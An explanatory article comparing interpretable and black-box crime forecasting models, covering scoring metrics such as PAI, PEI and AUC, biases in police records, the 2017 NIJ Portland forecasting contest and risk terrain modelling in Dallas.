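# Interpretable regression and tree models for crime forecasting: accuracy, transparency and fairness to communities

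## What a crime forecast is and how it is scored

Crime forecasting uses past records to estimate where in a city the police will record new crimes, and in which coming day, week or month. It relies on an old observation in criminology that crime clusters. In *Comparing Machine Learning-Based Crime Predictions Across Micro-Geographic Units*, Khalfa and Hardyns (2025) divided the Belgian city of Ghent into squares 50 metres wide and found that half of the residential burglaries fell in 2 percent of them. This is partly because such a fine grid has more squares than burglaries, but a measure that corrects for this still shows heavy concentration.

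Police use of such estimates to decide where officers go is usually called predictive policing. According to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, the term caught on in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on forecasting. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, paid seven agencies to develop models.

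Those models now range from a plain count of past incidents to deep neural networks. Some are interpretable, meaning that a person can follow the whole calculation, which might consist of ten coefficients or ten rules. Others are black boxes, either because they are too large for anyone to follow or because their owner keeps the workings secret. This raises three questions: whether interpretable models forecast as well as black boxes, what officers and the public gain from being able to read a model, and how biased police records affect both kinds.

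The R Street Institute's account draws on a 2013 RAND Corporation guide that divides prediction into four kinds: where and when crimes will happen, who will commit them, who will be the victims, and who committed past crimes. Unlike a score for a person, which applies wherever that person goes, a forecast of places assigns a risk to an area and names nobody, though it still affects the residents of the streets that police then patrol.

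### From police records to a patrol list

The work in Ghent shows the usual steps. Khalfa and Hardyns laid a grid over the city's 158 square kilometres, trying squares from 50 to 500 metres a side, as well as hexagons and street segments for comparison. They took police records of burglary, aggressive theft and battery from 2013 to 2018 and counted them by cell and month. Burglary victims often cannot give an exact time, so the researchers used the midpoint of the recorded time range and dropped any event whose range exceeded seven days.

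Khalfa and Hardyns then built a table with one row for each cell in each month and 56 inputs per row. The inputs covered past crime in the cell, nearby places from OpenStreetMap, weather, season, and estimates of how much traffic a street is likely to get because of its position in the network. They fitted a model to the rows for 2013 to 2017 to learn which inputs went with crime, then used it to give every cell a probability of crime for each month of 2018. They flagged the cells with the highest probabilities, up to 5 percent of the city. The 5 percent limit represents limited patrol capacity, since a force has too few officers to patrol every risky cell.

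Other studies make different choices. *A systematic review on spatial crime forecasting* (Kounadi, Ristea and colleagues, 2020) covers 32 studies, with forecast periods ranging from three hours to a year. The most common period was a month, and 20 of the studies used grid cells. In *From Data to Action*, Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana (2026) used 555 squares in Newark, New Jersey, each 1,000 feet on a side, and forecast by month because community organisers plan by the month. They also added census data. Census areas do not match the squares, so they divided each figure among the squares by overlap, as if people were spread evenly across each census area. Their weather readings came from a single station at the airport, so every square has the same weather in a given month. Weather alone therefore cannot move one square above another in the ranking, though it can raise or lower the forecasts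 across the whole map.

The simplest forecast, a prior-count baseline, ranks cells by how many crimes the police recorded there before. Kernel density estimation (KDE) smooths the past crimes into a continuous map, so that a burglary just over a cell's border also counts toward that cell. A common version gives each past crime the weight e^(−d²/l²), where d is its distance from the cell and l is a spread that the analyst chooses. A crime at distance l then counts for 0.37 of a crime at distance zero, and one at twice that distance for 0.02. Analysts can give older crimes less weight in the same way.

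### Two models a person can read

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the inputs for a cell, and the b's are constants fitted to past data. The second line converts z, which can take any value, to a number between 0 and 1. One of the regressions that Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana fitted to aggravated assaults and homicides in Newark has a single input, the cell's average monthly count of these crimes over the past six months. The intercept b₀ is −2.360 and the slope b₁ is 0.839. For a cell that averaged one such crime a month, z = −2.360 + 0.839 × 1 = −1.521, and the risk for the coming month is 1 / (1 + e^1.521), or about 18 percent. The risk is 34 percent for a cell that averaged two and 8.6 percent for a cell that averaged none.

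Anyone can check those figures with a pocket calculator. The model's weakness is that it gives the same 8.6 percent to every cell with no recorded incidents in the half-year, so it cannot rank those cells. Adding more inputs breaks the ties. Risk terrain modelling, which many police forces use, is a regression of the same kind whose inputs are features of places, such as bars or bus stops.

A decision tree makes forecasts by splitting the data into groups instead of weighting the inputs. Starting with all the data in one group, it tries every cut-off value of every input and keeps the split that makes the areas within each new group most alike. For crime rates, this means the split with the smallest residual sum of squares, which is the sum of the squared differences between each area's rate and its group's average. Suppose four boroughs have crime rates of 5, 6, 9 and 12 (in thousands per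 100,000 residents) and children make up 24, 22, 19 and 17 percent of their populations. The average rate is 8, and the squared differences add up to 30. A cut between 22 and 19 percent separates the boroughs with rates of 5 and 6 from those with 9 and 12, and reduces the sum to 5. The other two possible cuts give 18 and 8.7, so the middle cut is best. The search then repeats within each group until a stopping rule ends it. The final groups are called leaves, and the forecast for an area is the average of its leaf.

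A tree keeps growing without a strict stopping rule. In *Crime reduction through public healthcare*, Fässler and Moews (2026) mainly wanted to know whether referrals to mental health services were associated with lower crime in the boroughs of Greater London. They fitted trees to two years of borough data and tested them on the next year, April 2019 to March 2020. The tree without limits had 127 nodes, 64 of them leaves, and reached an R² of 0.815, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than giving every borough the average. They rejected it because it was unreadable, and searched for better settings by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest. The resulting tree reaches a leaf after at most three questions.

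| | Unconstrained tree | Smaller tree |
|---|---|---|
| Most questions before a leaf | 12 | 3 |
| R² in the test year | 0.815 | 0.723 |
| Average error (crimes per 100,000 residents) | 660 | 700 |

The average error rose by 6 percent, on crime rates that average about 6,800. R² fell by more than that increase suggests, probably because of Westminster. Large errors lower R² disproportionately, and Westminster's crime rate is more than two and a half times the average. The smaller tree had to keep at least four rows of data in each leaf, and Westminster had only two, so the tree's forecast for Westminster had to be an average that included somewhere with less crime.

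The large tree may not have learned much more. It had 64 leaves for 64 rows of data (32 boroughs over two years), so each row very likely had its own leaf. If so, a borough in the test year would tend to fall into one of its own earlier leaves, because the inputs hardly change from year to year (the deprivation score was the same in all three years). The forecast would then be little more than the borough's crime rate from an earlier year. Fässler and Moews could have tested this by comparing their trees with a forecast that simply reused earlier rates, but they compared them only with a polynomial regression, which did worse. The choice of year also affected accuracy more than the size of the tree did. When they repeated the exercise for one year earlier, the small tree had the same structure but an R² of only 0.579.

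Readers can question the small tree's reasoning, which they could not do with a tree of 127 nodes. It first splits boroughs by the share of residents under 17 and gives higher forecasts to those with fewer children, although research on offending finds that teenagers offend most. Fässler and Moews suggest that a low share of children may indicate a commercial or tourist district, and that their age bracket mixes teenagers with small children.

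The London figures show what a split is and what a tree loses when it is pruned, but they should not be compared with scores for grid cells. Differences between whole boroughs are easier to forecast than next month's robbery on a particular block. Yearly forecasts for whole boroughs are also far too coarse for directing patrols.

### Forests, boosted trees and explanations after the fact

Single trees are unstable, particularly with little data, so the standard solution is to combine many. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, each grown on a random part of the data, so the errors peculiar to individual trees tend to cancel out. Boosting grows trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. The Ghent forecasts came from XGBoost, a widely used boosting program.

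Both methods often forecast better than a single tree, but they are harder to interpret because each forecast combines many trees. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana's boosted model for Newark has 500. Even if each tree had only eight leaves, the most that three successive yes-or-no questions can produce, the model would have 4,000 leaves, and the risk for one cell would be a sum over 500 of them, one from each tree. A person could follow any single tree and still not know why one cell ranks above its neighbour.

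One response is to keep the large model and add a post-hoc explanation, which is a summary, written after training, of how the model seems to use its inputs. Often this is a list of inputs ranked by importance. Another is to train a small model from the start, so that its calculation is also its explanation. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana choose the small model because decisions in criminal justice carry high stakes and crime forecasts are still far from perfect. They add that a readable model is easier to debug and can help build public trust. Researchers disagree about how far to trust post-hoc explanations.

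They also give a usable test for "interpretable", taken from earlier work in machine learning. The model should have few parts (they allow ten), and a person should be able to work through the whole calculation. Each part should make sense by itself, and the inputs should mean something to the people who will use the forecast. A model's size matters more than its type, since a tree with 127 nodes fails this test while one with four questions passes most of it. Secrecy is a separate obstacle, because even a formula with three terms is a black box to the public if a company will not publish it.

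### Four scores on one invented city

In a hypothetical city divided into 1,000 cells, the police record 50 robberies in one month. The robberies occur in 40 cells, ten of which have two each and the rest one. A model ranks all 1,000 cells, and the police have enough officers to cover 100. Of the 100 top-ranked cells, 16 have at least one robbery, and those 16 contain 24 of the 50 robberies.

Recall, which some studies call the hit rate or sensitivity, is the share of cells with crime that the forecast flagged, here 16 of 40, or 40 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cells that had crime, here 16 of 100, or 16 percent. The predictive accuracy index (PAI) is the share of crime captured divided by the share of area flagged. Here that is 48 percent divided by 10 percent, or 4.8, so the flagged cells held 4.8 times as many robberies as the same number of randomly chosen cells would hold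 on average.

Plain accuracy is the share of all cells, with or without crime, that the forecast got right, which here is 89 percent. A forecast that flags no cells would score 96 percent, because it would be right about the 960 quiet ones. When crime is rare, a model can score high on accuracy by predicting none, and crime in small cells is nearly always rare. In Newark, for example, about 4 percent of cell-months had a robbery. Accuracy was still the most common score in the 32 studies that Kounadi and colleagues reviewed. Nine studies used it, some of them as their only score.

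| | No cells flagged | Top 10 flagged | Top 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cells with a robbery | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| Robberies captured (of 50) | 0 | 9 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% | 89% |
| Recall | 0% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Precision | undefined | 50% | 16% |
| PAI | undefined | 18 | 4.8 |

The table also shows how easily a PAI can mislead. The last two columns use the same model and ranking and differ only in the number of flagged cells, yet the PAI goes from 4.8 to 18. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana found the same pattern in the Newark data and warn against reporting only the top of a ranking. Kounadi and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to divide the PAI by the highest value that any forecast could have reached with the same number of cells. The best possible list of ten cells would contain the ten with two robberies each, for a PAI of 40, and the best list of 100 would contain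 every robbery, for a PAI of 10. The model reaches 45 percent of the possible score with ten cells and 48 percent with 100, so the short list no longer looks better.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model ranks a random cell with crime above a random cell without it. Calculating it doesn't require picking a number of cells. The invented city has 40 × 960 = 38,400 pairs of one cell with a robbery and one without. If the cell with the robbery ranks higher in 30,720 of them, the AUC is 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

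Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana prefer AUC as the main measure for comparing models, because the top of any ranking consists of places everyone already knows about, such as Times Square for robbery. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to learn what is associated with crime across a whole city. It is weaker for planning patrols, because ordering the 600th and 900th cells correctly raises AUC as much as ordering two cells at the top correctly, even though no officer will visit the 600th or 900th. A model can also have an AUC of 0.80 and a precision of only 16 percent, as in the invented city, where 84 of the 100 patrolled cells have no robbery. For patrols, recall and precision within the area a force can cover are more useful, provided that every model in the comparison flags an area of the same size.

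### Crimes the records leave out

All four scores compare a forecast with police records, which leave out many crimes. Many victims never call the police, some because they fear reprisals and others because they think the police could or would do nothing. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), which reports on the US government's victim survey, found that the police heard of 48 percent of violent victimizations and 30 percent of property victimizations. The rate was 75 percent for motor vehicle theft and 41 percent for burglary, so an American burglary forecast uses records of only about two burglaries in five. *Crime in England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics [ONS], 2026) puts the reported share at 36 percent of the crimes the ONS survey covers, excluding fraud and computer misuse.

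Unreported crimes distort a ranking mainly when reporting rates differ between cells. If two cells each suffer ten burglaries, but residents report six in one and three in the other, any model that learns from the records will tend to rank the first cell well above the second, whether it has one coefficient or 500 trees.

Other crimes enter the records because an officer discovers them, for example by finding cannabis in a search. Records of discovered crime depend on where officers are and whom they stop, while records of reported crime depend on a victim or witness coming forward. The closest official division is in the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026), which separates victim-based offences from offences against society at large. This matches the distinction only loosely, because the second group includes public order offences, which a bystander may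 well report. The second group also includes 231,130 drug offences and 62,347 weapon possession offences in the year to March 2026. The Home Office warns that police activity such as stop and search can influence the trends in both these offence types.

Victim surveys give a rough check on reported crime, but not on drug possession, which the ONS survey does not cover because there is no victim to interview. A forecast of drug offences can create a feedback loop, in which officers go to the forecast location, find drugs there, and add records that raise the next forecast. Recall, precision, PAI and AUC would not reveal this loop because they would count each find as a success for the model.

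## Portland, 2017: a forecasting contest and a spreadsheet

In September 2016 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) opened a contest to forecast where people in Portland, Oregon, would call the police the following spring. It released records of calls from March 2012 onward and updated them until the end of February 2017. Students, small teams and large businesses competed in separate divisions for a total of $1.2 million. Contestants filed their forecasts in the last week of February. They could submit up to 20, one for each combination of four categories of call (burglary, street crime, theft of auto and all calls for service) and five periods, which all began on 1 March and ranged from one week to three months.

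A call is not a confirmed crime. The street crime category ranged from armed robbery to disturbances, and the theft of auto category included calls about recovered vehicles. But most of the records come from 911 calls, so they are closer to crime reported by the public than to crime discovered by police.

Most forecasting studies test on old data. The researchers who forecast crime in Ghent for 2018, for example, already had the 2018 records. Someone in that position can try thirty combinations of cell size and inputs and publish the one that does best in the test year. Even without any cheating, the best of thirty will usually owe part of its score to luck. Portland's contestants could not choose a model this way because the calls that would decide the contest had not yet come in. They also all had the same police data, and NIJ computed all the scores.

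The design is still limited to one city and one spring, and its five periods overlap. Calls from the first week of March count in all five, so the 20 forecasts provide far fewer than 20 independent tests.

NIJ let contestants draw their own grids, as long as all the cells had the same size and shape. Each cell had to cover between 62,500 and 360,000 square feet, the area of a square with sides of 250 to 600 feet. The flagged cells had to total between 0.25 and 0.75 square miles of the 147.71-square-mile police district.

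NIJ scored each forecast by PAI and by a second measure, the prediction efficiency index (PEI):

PEI = n / n*

Here n is the number of calls in the flagged cells, and n* is the most that any set of cells with the same total area could have captured on that grid. This score is the remedy for PAI that Kounadi and colleagues describe, and it was 0.48 for the 100 flagged cells in the invented city. Each division had 40 prizes, one for each score on each of the 20 forecasts.

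### A grid tuned to the score

George Mohler, a co-founder of the predictive policing company PredPol, and Michael Porter entered the large-business division under the name PASDA. They explain in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts* that they optimised the grid itself. They used rectangles of the smallest permitted area, which left the height of the rectangles and the position and angle of the grid to choose.

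For any choice of the three, their program laid the grid over Portland, counted past calls in each cell, fitted a model to the counts and calculated the PAI of its forecast for an earlier period. A search routine then adjusted the grid and repeated the process to raise the PAI. They did this with a random forest and a regression, and used the spring of 2016 to choose which model and grid to enter for each forecast. The grid they entered for street crime had rectangles running from northeast to southwest.

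PASDA won 9 of the 20 PAI prizes in its division. Across all three divisions, it had four first places on PAI, as many as any other team, and finished in the top three 13 times. In its three-month forecast for street crime, 1,253 of the 8,480 calls (15 percent) came from the flagged cells, which covered 0.17 percent of the city. The team did not aim for the PEI prizes and won none.

Mohler and Porter also ran their random forest on an ordinary fixed grid, which gives an idea of how much the rotation contributed:

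| PAI of the same kind of random forest | Fixed grid | Rotated grid |
|---|---|---|
| Street crime | 78.75 | 84.99 |
| Burglary | 13.59 | 18.12 |
| Theft of auto | 32.57 | 34.90 |
| All calls | 59.12 | 61.26 |

The burglary score rose by exactly a third, so the gain may consist of one or two extra burglaries, for example if the count rose from 3 to 4 or from 6 to 8. The other scores rose by 4 to 8 percent.

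Moving the cells of a grid can raise PAI without any new knowledge of crime. In *Learning to rank spatio-temporal event hotspots*, Mohler, Porter and colleagues (2020) give an example with four crimes, each in a different cell of a 16-cell grid. The best two cells capture half the crimes in an eighth of the area, for a PAI of 4. If the cells can slide off the grid lines, two cells of the same size can capture the same four crimes, for a PAI of 8. PEI would be 1 in both cases, because each forecast captures as many crimes as its cells allow.

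Cell size has a similar effect. A 600-foot square has 5.76 times the area of a 250-foot square. If all the calls in the large square come from one building, flagging only the small square around it captures the same calls and gives a PAI 5.76 times as high.

The one-month street crime forecasts show how much this mattered. According to Conduent Public Safety Solutions' *Real Time Crime Forecasting Challenge* (2017), the company used 600-foot squares, flagged 20 of them and captured 282 calls. The best 20 squares would have captured 300, so its PEI was 0.94, which won the PEI prize in the large-business division. The company reports a PAI of 7.4, but NIJ's formula gives about 60 with the 2,680 street crime calls that Mohler and Porter report for the month. PASDA flagged nearly the same total area, split into about 112 small rectangles, and won the PAI prize with a score of about 88. A perfect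 forecast on Conduent's grid would have scored only about 64.

Mohler and Porter argue that the choice between PAI and PEI rarely matters, because the two scores can diverge only if the size of the flagged area varies. That is true when everyone uses the same grid, but Conduent and PASDA flagged almost the same area, and different entries still did better on each score.

NIJ's own review found the same pattern among the 62 algorithms it tested. Hunt (2018), in *NIJ’s Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*, reports that algorithms with smaller cells and smaller flagged areas tended to have higher PAI but not higher PEI. Hunt warns that switching to smaller cells could raise a police department's measured effectiveness even if its strategy works no better.

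A fine grid does capture more calls, which would benefit a force that can send officers to exact corners, but that force would have to cover 112 scattered spots instead of 20 blocks. PEI is the safer of the two scores for comparing models when contestants draw their own grids, although a coarse grid can make a high PEI easier to reach.

### The kernel entry

Four researchers entered the same division as Team Kernel Glitches and tuned their model to PEI. Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods*. The model starts from several KDE maps, each made from the calls of a different past period, such as last week and the week before. It then combines them:

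expected calls in a cell = e^(g₁K₁ + g₂K₂ + … + s)

K₁ is the cell's value on the most recent map, K₂ its value on the map before that, and so on. The g's are weights, fitted to past data, that determine how quickly old calls lose importance. The last term, s, is a smooth surface over space and time that captures patterns missing from the maps. The team built it by adding up sine and cosine waves, as few as 10 for some forecasts and more than 700 for others. They penalized large weights to make the model less likely to fit noise.

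The team spent most of its effort choosing settings. It searched over cell size, shape, angle, flagged area, the number of past maps and the amount of smoothing, and kept the combination with the best average PEI in earlier years. No combination was best throughout. For one-week forecasts of burglary and car theft, more than 40 percent of the combinations scored zero.

The entry won seven prizes for PEI and two for PAI, the latter for burglary over one and two weeks. Flaxman and colleagues later compared it with a plain KDE map that used textbook settings. The full model did better in 18 of the 20 forecasts, with a PEI higher by 0.16 on average. The exceptions were burglary over two and three months, but in other forecasts of burglary and car theft the plain map often captured no calls.

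They also removed the surface of waves and kept only the weighted KDE maps. The full model beat this reduced version in three-quarters of the forecasts, by 0.05 on average. Most of the full model's advantage over the plain map therefore came from choosing good settings for a fairly simple model, as Flaxman and colleagues conclude. Finding those settings took a computing cluster, but the result can be a short formula in which an analyst can see how much each past period counts.

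Grid choice mattered much less here than for PASDA. Free rotation raised PEI by only 0.029 and a free choice of cell dimensions by 0.019, as expected of a score that compares each forecast with the best possible one on its own grid.

### A spreadsheet that won a prize

The criminologists YongJei Lee, SooHyun O and John Eck built their algorithm in Microsoft Excel. It uses two standard explanations of why crime returns to the same places. The first, called population heterogeneity or the "flag" account, is that some places have lasting features that attract crime. The second, called state dependence or "boost", is that one crime makes another more likely soon afterwards, for example because a burglar comes back.

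In *A Theory-Driven Algorithm for Real-Time Crime Hot Spot Forecasting, Report to NIJ*, Lee, O and Eck (2017) turn each explanation into a forecasting step. The first step finds places that consistently have crime in the month to be forecast, apparently by comparing that month across years. The second counts the crimes there in the period just before the forecast. For a March forecast, a cell that had street crime every March and many crimes this February would rank high, and anyone who can use a spreadsheet could check why.

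The spreadsheet was very probably entered in the contest rather than made afterwards. Lee's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a $10,000 award from the contest in 2017, the value of one prize in the small-team division. It also describes a later talk as an application of the "NIJ-awarded" algorithm. The University of Colorado's *Lee wins crime predicting prize* also names Lee as part of a winning team. NIJ gave prizes only for forecasts filed before the calls came in. NIJ's list of winners uses team names, so it does not show which prize Lee's team won. The report to NIJ leaves forecasts of less than a month for future work, which suggests that the prize was for one of the longer periods.

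A prize is stronger evidence of a good forecast in some categories than in others. *Analysis and Prediction of Call For Service Data* (Koontz, 2017) describes a one-person entry that used the same KDE map for all five periods, made from 2016 calls with a standard software function. In a trial on car thefts in January 2017, the map captured 4 of 287 calls, for a PEI of 0.04. The entry still tied with seven others for the PEI prize for one-week burglary.

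Portland had only 20 burglary calls that week. The eight teams probably tied because each captured the same very small number of calls, perhaps one. The National Institute of Justice also recorded four-way ties among the students on both scores for burglary over one and two weeks. Entries that flag different areas are unlikely to have equal PAIs unless they all score zero, so the students may have tied by capturing no calls.

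Lee, O and Eck (2020) later applied their Portland method to Cincinnati. In the journal version of *A Theory-Driven Algorithm for Real-Time Crime Hot Spot Forecasting*, they report high accuracy and efficiency in both cities and suggest that researchers reconsider earlier forecasting models. They stress transparency because the workings of most such models are not disclosed. The contest did little to change that, since its rules required winners to let NIJ publish their maps but did not require the same for their methods.

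In *Flag and boost theories for hot spot forecasting*, Lee and O (2020) applied the same two steps in Colorado Springs, and Lee presented an application of the model to that city's police department in 2019. These studies show that the method can be used in a new city with little trouble. They are weaker evidence of its accuracy, because its designers ran both studies and the two articles' abstracts give no scores to compare with those of PASDA or Kernel Glitches.

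### Simple and complex models on the same calls

Hunt reports that no algorithm did well across all categories and periods, but gives no score for a prior-count baseline, so NIJ's review doesn't show how much the winners improved on a list of last year's busiest cells. Mohler and colleagues partly addressed this after the contest by fitting several standard models to the Portland data and scoring the models' three-month forecasts against the contest's results.

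They also tested their own new method, CrimeRank, which uses boosted trees but adds each tree to raise PAI directly. It then scores many overlapping cells and picks the highest-scoring ones that do not overlap. The contest's rules did not allow such free-floating cells.

| PAI, three-month forecasts | Street crime | All calls |
|---|---|---|
| KDE | 58.3 | 36.3 |
| Random forest | 68.7 | 19.4 |
| Neural network | 75.0 | 58.4 |
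| Regression | 84.2 | 57.5 |
| PASDA's contest entry | 87.0 | 58.8 |
| CrimeRank | 91.6 | 61.5 |
| CrimeRank with rotated cells | 100.6 | 64.5 |

The regression, which used only the number of calls in each of the past 52 weeks, came within about 3 percent of PASDA's entry on both scores. It clearly beat the neural network on street crime and trailed it by one point on all calls. CrimeRank did best, partly because its cells could rotate, which added nine points for street crime.

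The random forest's 19.4 for all calls probably reflects its inputs more than the method. In Mohler and Porter's own trials, a forest on a fixed grid scored about 59 for all calls. That forest used counts pooled over several months and included the other categories of call. This is a reason to be cautious about any table in which a new method beats standard ones, because the new method's designers usually spend less effort tuning its rivals. Mohler and colleagues also knew the contest's results when they made this comparison, so it lacks the contest's main strength.

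PASDA's entry provides better evidence on simple models. Mohler and Porter prepared both a random forest and a regression for each of the 20 forecasts, each with its own tuned grid. The regression had the higher PAI in 12 of them. For street crime and all calls, the two models' PAIs were never more than three points apart. The widest gap, 14.3 points for burglary over two weeks, reflects a difference of one burglary.

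The regressions were small enough to read. A penalty set most of the weights to zero, which left between 5 and 12 inputs, depending on the category. Each input is a count of past calls of one type in the cell, in which a call from u days ago has the weight

θ(1 − θ)^(u − 1)

A larger θ makes calls lose weight faster as they age. In the model for street crime, the two inputs with the most weight were both counts of earlier street crime. One used θ = 0.001, so a call takes almost two years to lose half its weight, and the other used θ = 0.02, which shortens that to 34 days. The model therefore relies mainly on a cell's long record and its last few weeks, much like the two steps in Lee, O and Eck's spreadsheet.

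Mohler and Porter chose between a forest and a regression by comparing how they performed in the spring of 2016. In 11 of the 20 forecasts they entered, the model they chose did worse than the other. When a careful test on the previous year's data is no better than chance for choosing between the two, there is little reason to give up a readable model for a forest.

Some categories also leave more room for improvement than others. Flaxman and colleagues report that the best PEI of any contestant for all calls was nearly 0.9 over one week and levelled off at 0.97 over longer periods, where even a much better model could add only a few percent. For burglary, the best score rose little over longer periods, and they leave open whether this was due to chance or too little data. Over three months, the better of Mohler and Porter's two models captured 8 of Portland's 268 burglary calls, too few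 to be of much use in planning patrols.

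## Dallas: a random forest against a regression on places and a count of past robberies

The Portland regressions used only past calls, so they could rank places but could not show why one corner has more robberies than the next. The reasons matter to a city that wants to do more than send a patrol car. Researchers at Rutgers University developed risk terrain modelling (RTM) to look for them. Joel Caplan, one of its developers, gave The Markup (2023) the example of an analyst who finds that five or six carjackings all happened at gas stations near highway on-ramps and next to bus stops. That would make sense if the carjackers were using the highway to get away.

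The Dallas police were interested in buying the RTM software, according to criminologist Andrew Wheeler's *Recent Papers on Hot Spots of Crime in Dallas* (2020). Their 54 existing official hot spots covered about a fifth of the city and averaged more than a square mile each, so they were more like neighbourhoods. A city task force also wanted the software, for projects that did not involve the police. Wheeler expected a more complex model to forecast better and tested the idea without payment from either group. The Dallas Observer reported that the city moved to make RTM a critical part of its public safety strategy, with zoning and code enforcement as possible alternatives to more patrols.

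In *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, Wheeler and Steenbeek (2020) made long-term robbery forecasts for Dallas, divided into more than 200,000 cells of 200 by 200 feet. They compared a random forest of 500 trees with risk terrain modeling (RTM), kernel density estimation (KDE) and the count of past robberies as a baseline.

### How risk terrain modelling works

An analyst first lists the kinds of place that might attract crime, such as bars, liquor stores and bus stops. Wheeler (2020), in *RTM Deep Learning Style*, describes how each kind becomes a set of yes-or-no inputs. One test is whether the cell lies within, say, 100 metres of the nearest bar, and another is whether the smoothed density of bars around the cell is more than two standard deviations above average. The analyst repeats both tests at several distances. With twelve kinds of place and four distances,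 this makes 96 inputs, just under the limit of 100 that RTM's developers suggest.

The next step is a regression for counts:

expected crimes in a cell = e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is 1 if the cell passes the test and 0 otherwise. The fitting procedure chooses the b's that minimise the forecast error plus a penalty, λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + …). An input keeps a weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds, so most weights fall to zero. Cross-validation sets λ. A second penalty, on the squares of the weights, keeps any of them from growing very large. Wheeler and Steenbeek could not find the size of this second penalty in public descriptions of RTM, so they tried two values. A final search adds and drops the remaining inputs one at a time and keeps a single distance for each kind of place.

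The relative risk of a feature is e^b, the number by which it multiplies the forecast. Suppose the final model for an invented city has two inputs, a bar within 800 feet (b = 0.92, a relative risk of 2.5) and a bus stop within 400 feet (b = 0.47, a relative risk of 1.6). If a cell near neither can expect 0.05 robberies a year, the model has four possible forecasts:

| Cell | Calculation | Robberies per year |
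|---|---|---|
| Near neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Near a bus stop | 0.05 × 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Near a bar | 0.05 × 2.5 | 0.125 |
| Near both | 0.05 × 2.5 × 1.6 | 0.20 |

This is easy to follow, and it gives the city two kinds of place to look into. *Risk Terrain Modeling* (2015), an article by the method's developers, adds that the model can identify places where crime is likely even if none has occurred there yet, which a count of past crimes cannot do.

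Wheeler argues that the same simplicity limits RTM's accuracy. In the invented city, every bus stop raises the risk nearby by 60 percent, but in real cities most places of a given kind are fairly safe and only a few attract much crime. The extra risk also stops abruptly at 400 feet instead of fading with distance. Wheeler's *A latent variable approach to RTM using hidden layers in deep learning* describes a later experiment in which a model could combine several distances for each kind of place. The model often spread the weight among them, which suggests that RTM loses information by choosing one.

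RTM also does not estimate interactions, meaning cases where one feature matters only in the presence of another. Caplan's carjackings are an example, since the problem was at gas stations near on-ramps, not at gas stations in general. RTM could still lead an analyst to the right spots, because cells near a gas station, an on-ramp and a bus stop would have the highest scores. But if the model gave gas stations a relative risk above 1, it would also raise the score of every other gas station in the city. A decision tree can avoid this by splitting cells first by whether they are near a gas station and then by whether they are near an on-ramp.

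Analysts also can't assume that one city's relative risks hold in another. *The crime kaleidoscope revisited* (2026) applied RTM to assaults in ten Swedish cities and found that risk was often concentrated around convenience stores, bus stops and restaurants, but the strength and reach of these associations varied markedly between cities.

### The forest's small lead over a count

RTM's published scores do not establish how well it forecasts. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk terrain modelling (RTM)* lists PAIs from 1.71 for car theft to 41.04 for robbery. One study reported both the 1.71 and a score of 31.37 for assaults in spring. Since PAI depends on cell size and the area flagged, as the Portland contest showed, a comparison on the same cells and robberies is more informative.

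In Dallas, the forest greatly outperformed RTM and KDE on several measures of accuracy, but only slightly outperformed the count of past robberies. The count also did much better than RTM. Wheeler considers RTM about as accurate as KDE in a fair comparison.

For a police department, the comparison with the count matters more, because its analysts can produce a count in a spreadsheet without buying anything. The forest's 500 trees are therefore valuable only for what they add to the count, and in Dallas they added little. If Wheeler and Steenbeek had left out the count, the forest's results would have looked like strong evidence for black-box models.

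Even the forest's small lead may be partly due to how Wheeler and Steenbeek handled ties. A count gives the same rank to every cell with one past robbery. Among tied cells, Wheeler and Steenbeek put those with the fewest future robberies first, a common convention that gives each method its worst possible result. Suppose ten cells tie for the last five places on a patrol list, and two of the ten will have a robbery. A random choice of five would include one of the two on average, but the worst-case order includes neither. The rule affects a forest much less, because an average over 500 trees seldom gives two cells exactly the same forecast.

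The data on places may also have helped the forest a little, because some of it did not predate the robberies. The storefront data described businesses as of 2015, and the researchers collected most of the rest in 2018. Wheeler and Steenbeek do not see this as a large threat, because zoning in Dallas changes slowly.

The forest and the count are probably more alike than their sizes suggest. Like the large London tree, the forest may partly reproduce each place's earlier record, since each of its trees grows from a random sample that includes any given cell about 63 percent of the time. Wheeler and Steenbeek also trained a forest on map coordinates alone, with no information about bars or poverty. Such a forest can do little more than smooth the map of past robberies. Its forecasts were still excellent, though not as good as the full forest's.

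They trained another forest on the same inputs as RTM, and it also forecast very well. RTM's poor performance is therefore probably due more to its equation than to its data.

### Adding the residents to a model of places

Wheeler and Steenbeek fitted RTM with and without demographic factors and reported only the version with them, which was much more accurate on every measure. Because the demographic inputs were continuous, this version could produce many more distinct forecasts than yes-or-no features alone would allow, but the forest still beat it easily.

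One of the study's demographic measures is Simpson's index, the sum of the squared shares of white, Black and Hispanic residents in a census block group. If the shares are 80, 10 and 10 percent, the index is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. If each share is a third, it is 0.33. The index is the same whichever group makes up the 80 percent, so it measures how mixed an area is but not which group is the largest.

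The gain in accuracy works against RTM's original purpose of finding hazards that a city can act on. A city can move a bus stop or talk to the owner of a bar, but the ethnic mix of a block is not a hazard for the police to remove. A patrol plan that uses ethnic mix also sends officers to some streets partly because of who lives there. In a short regression, residents can at least see that this input is included and how much weight it has.

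### Summaries of a forest

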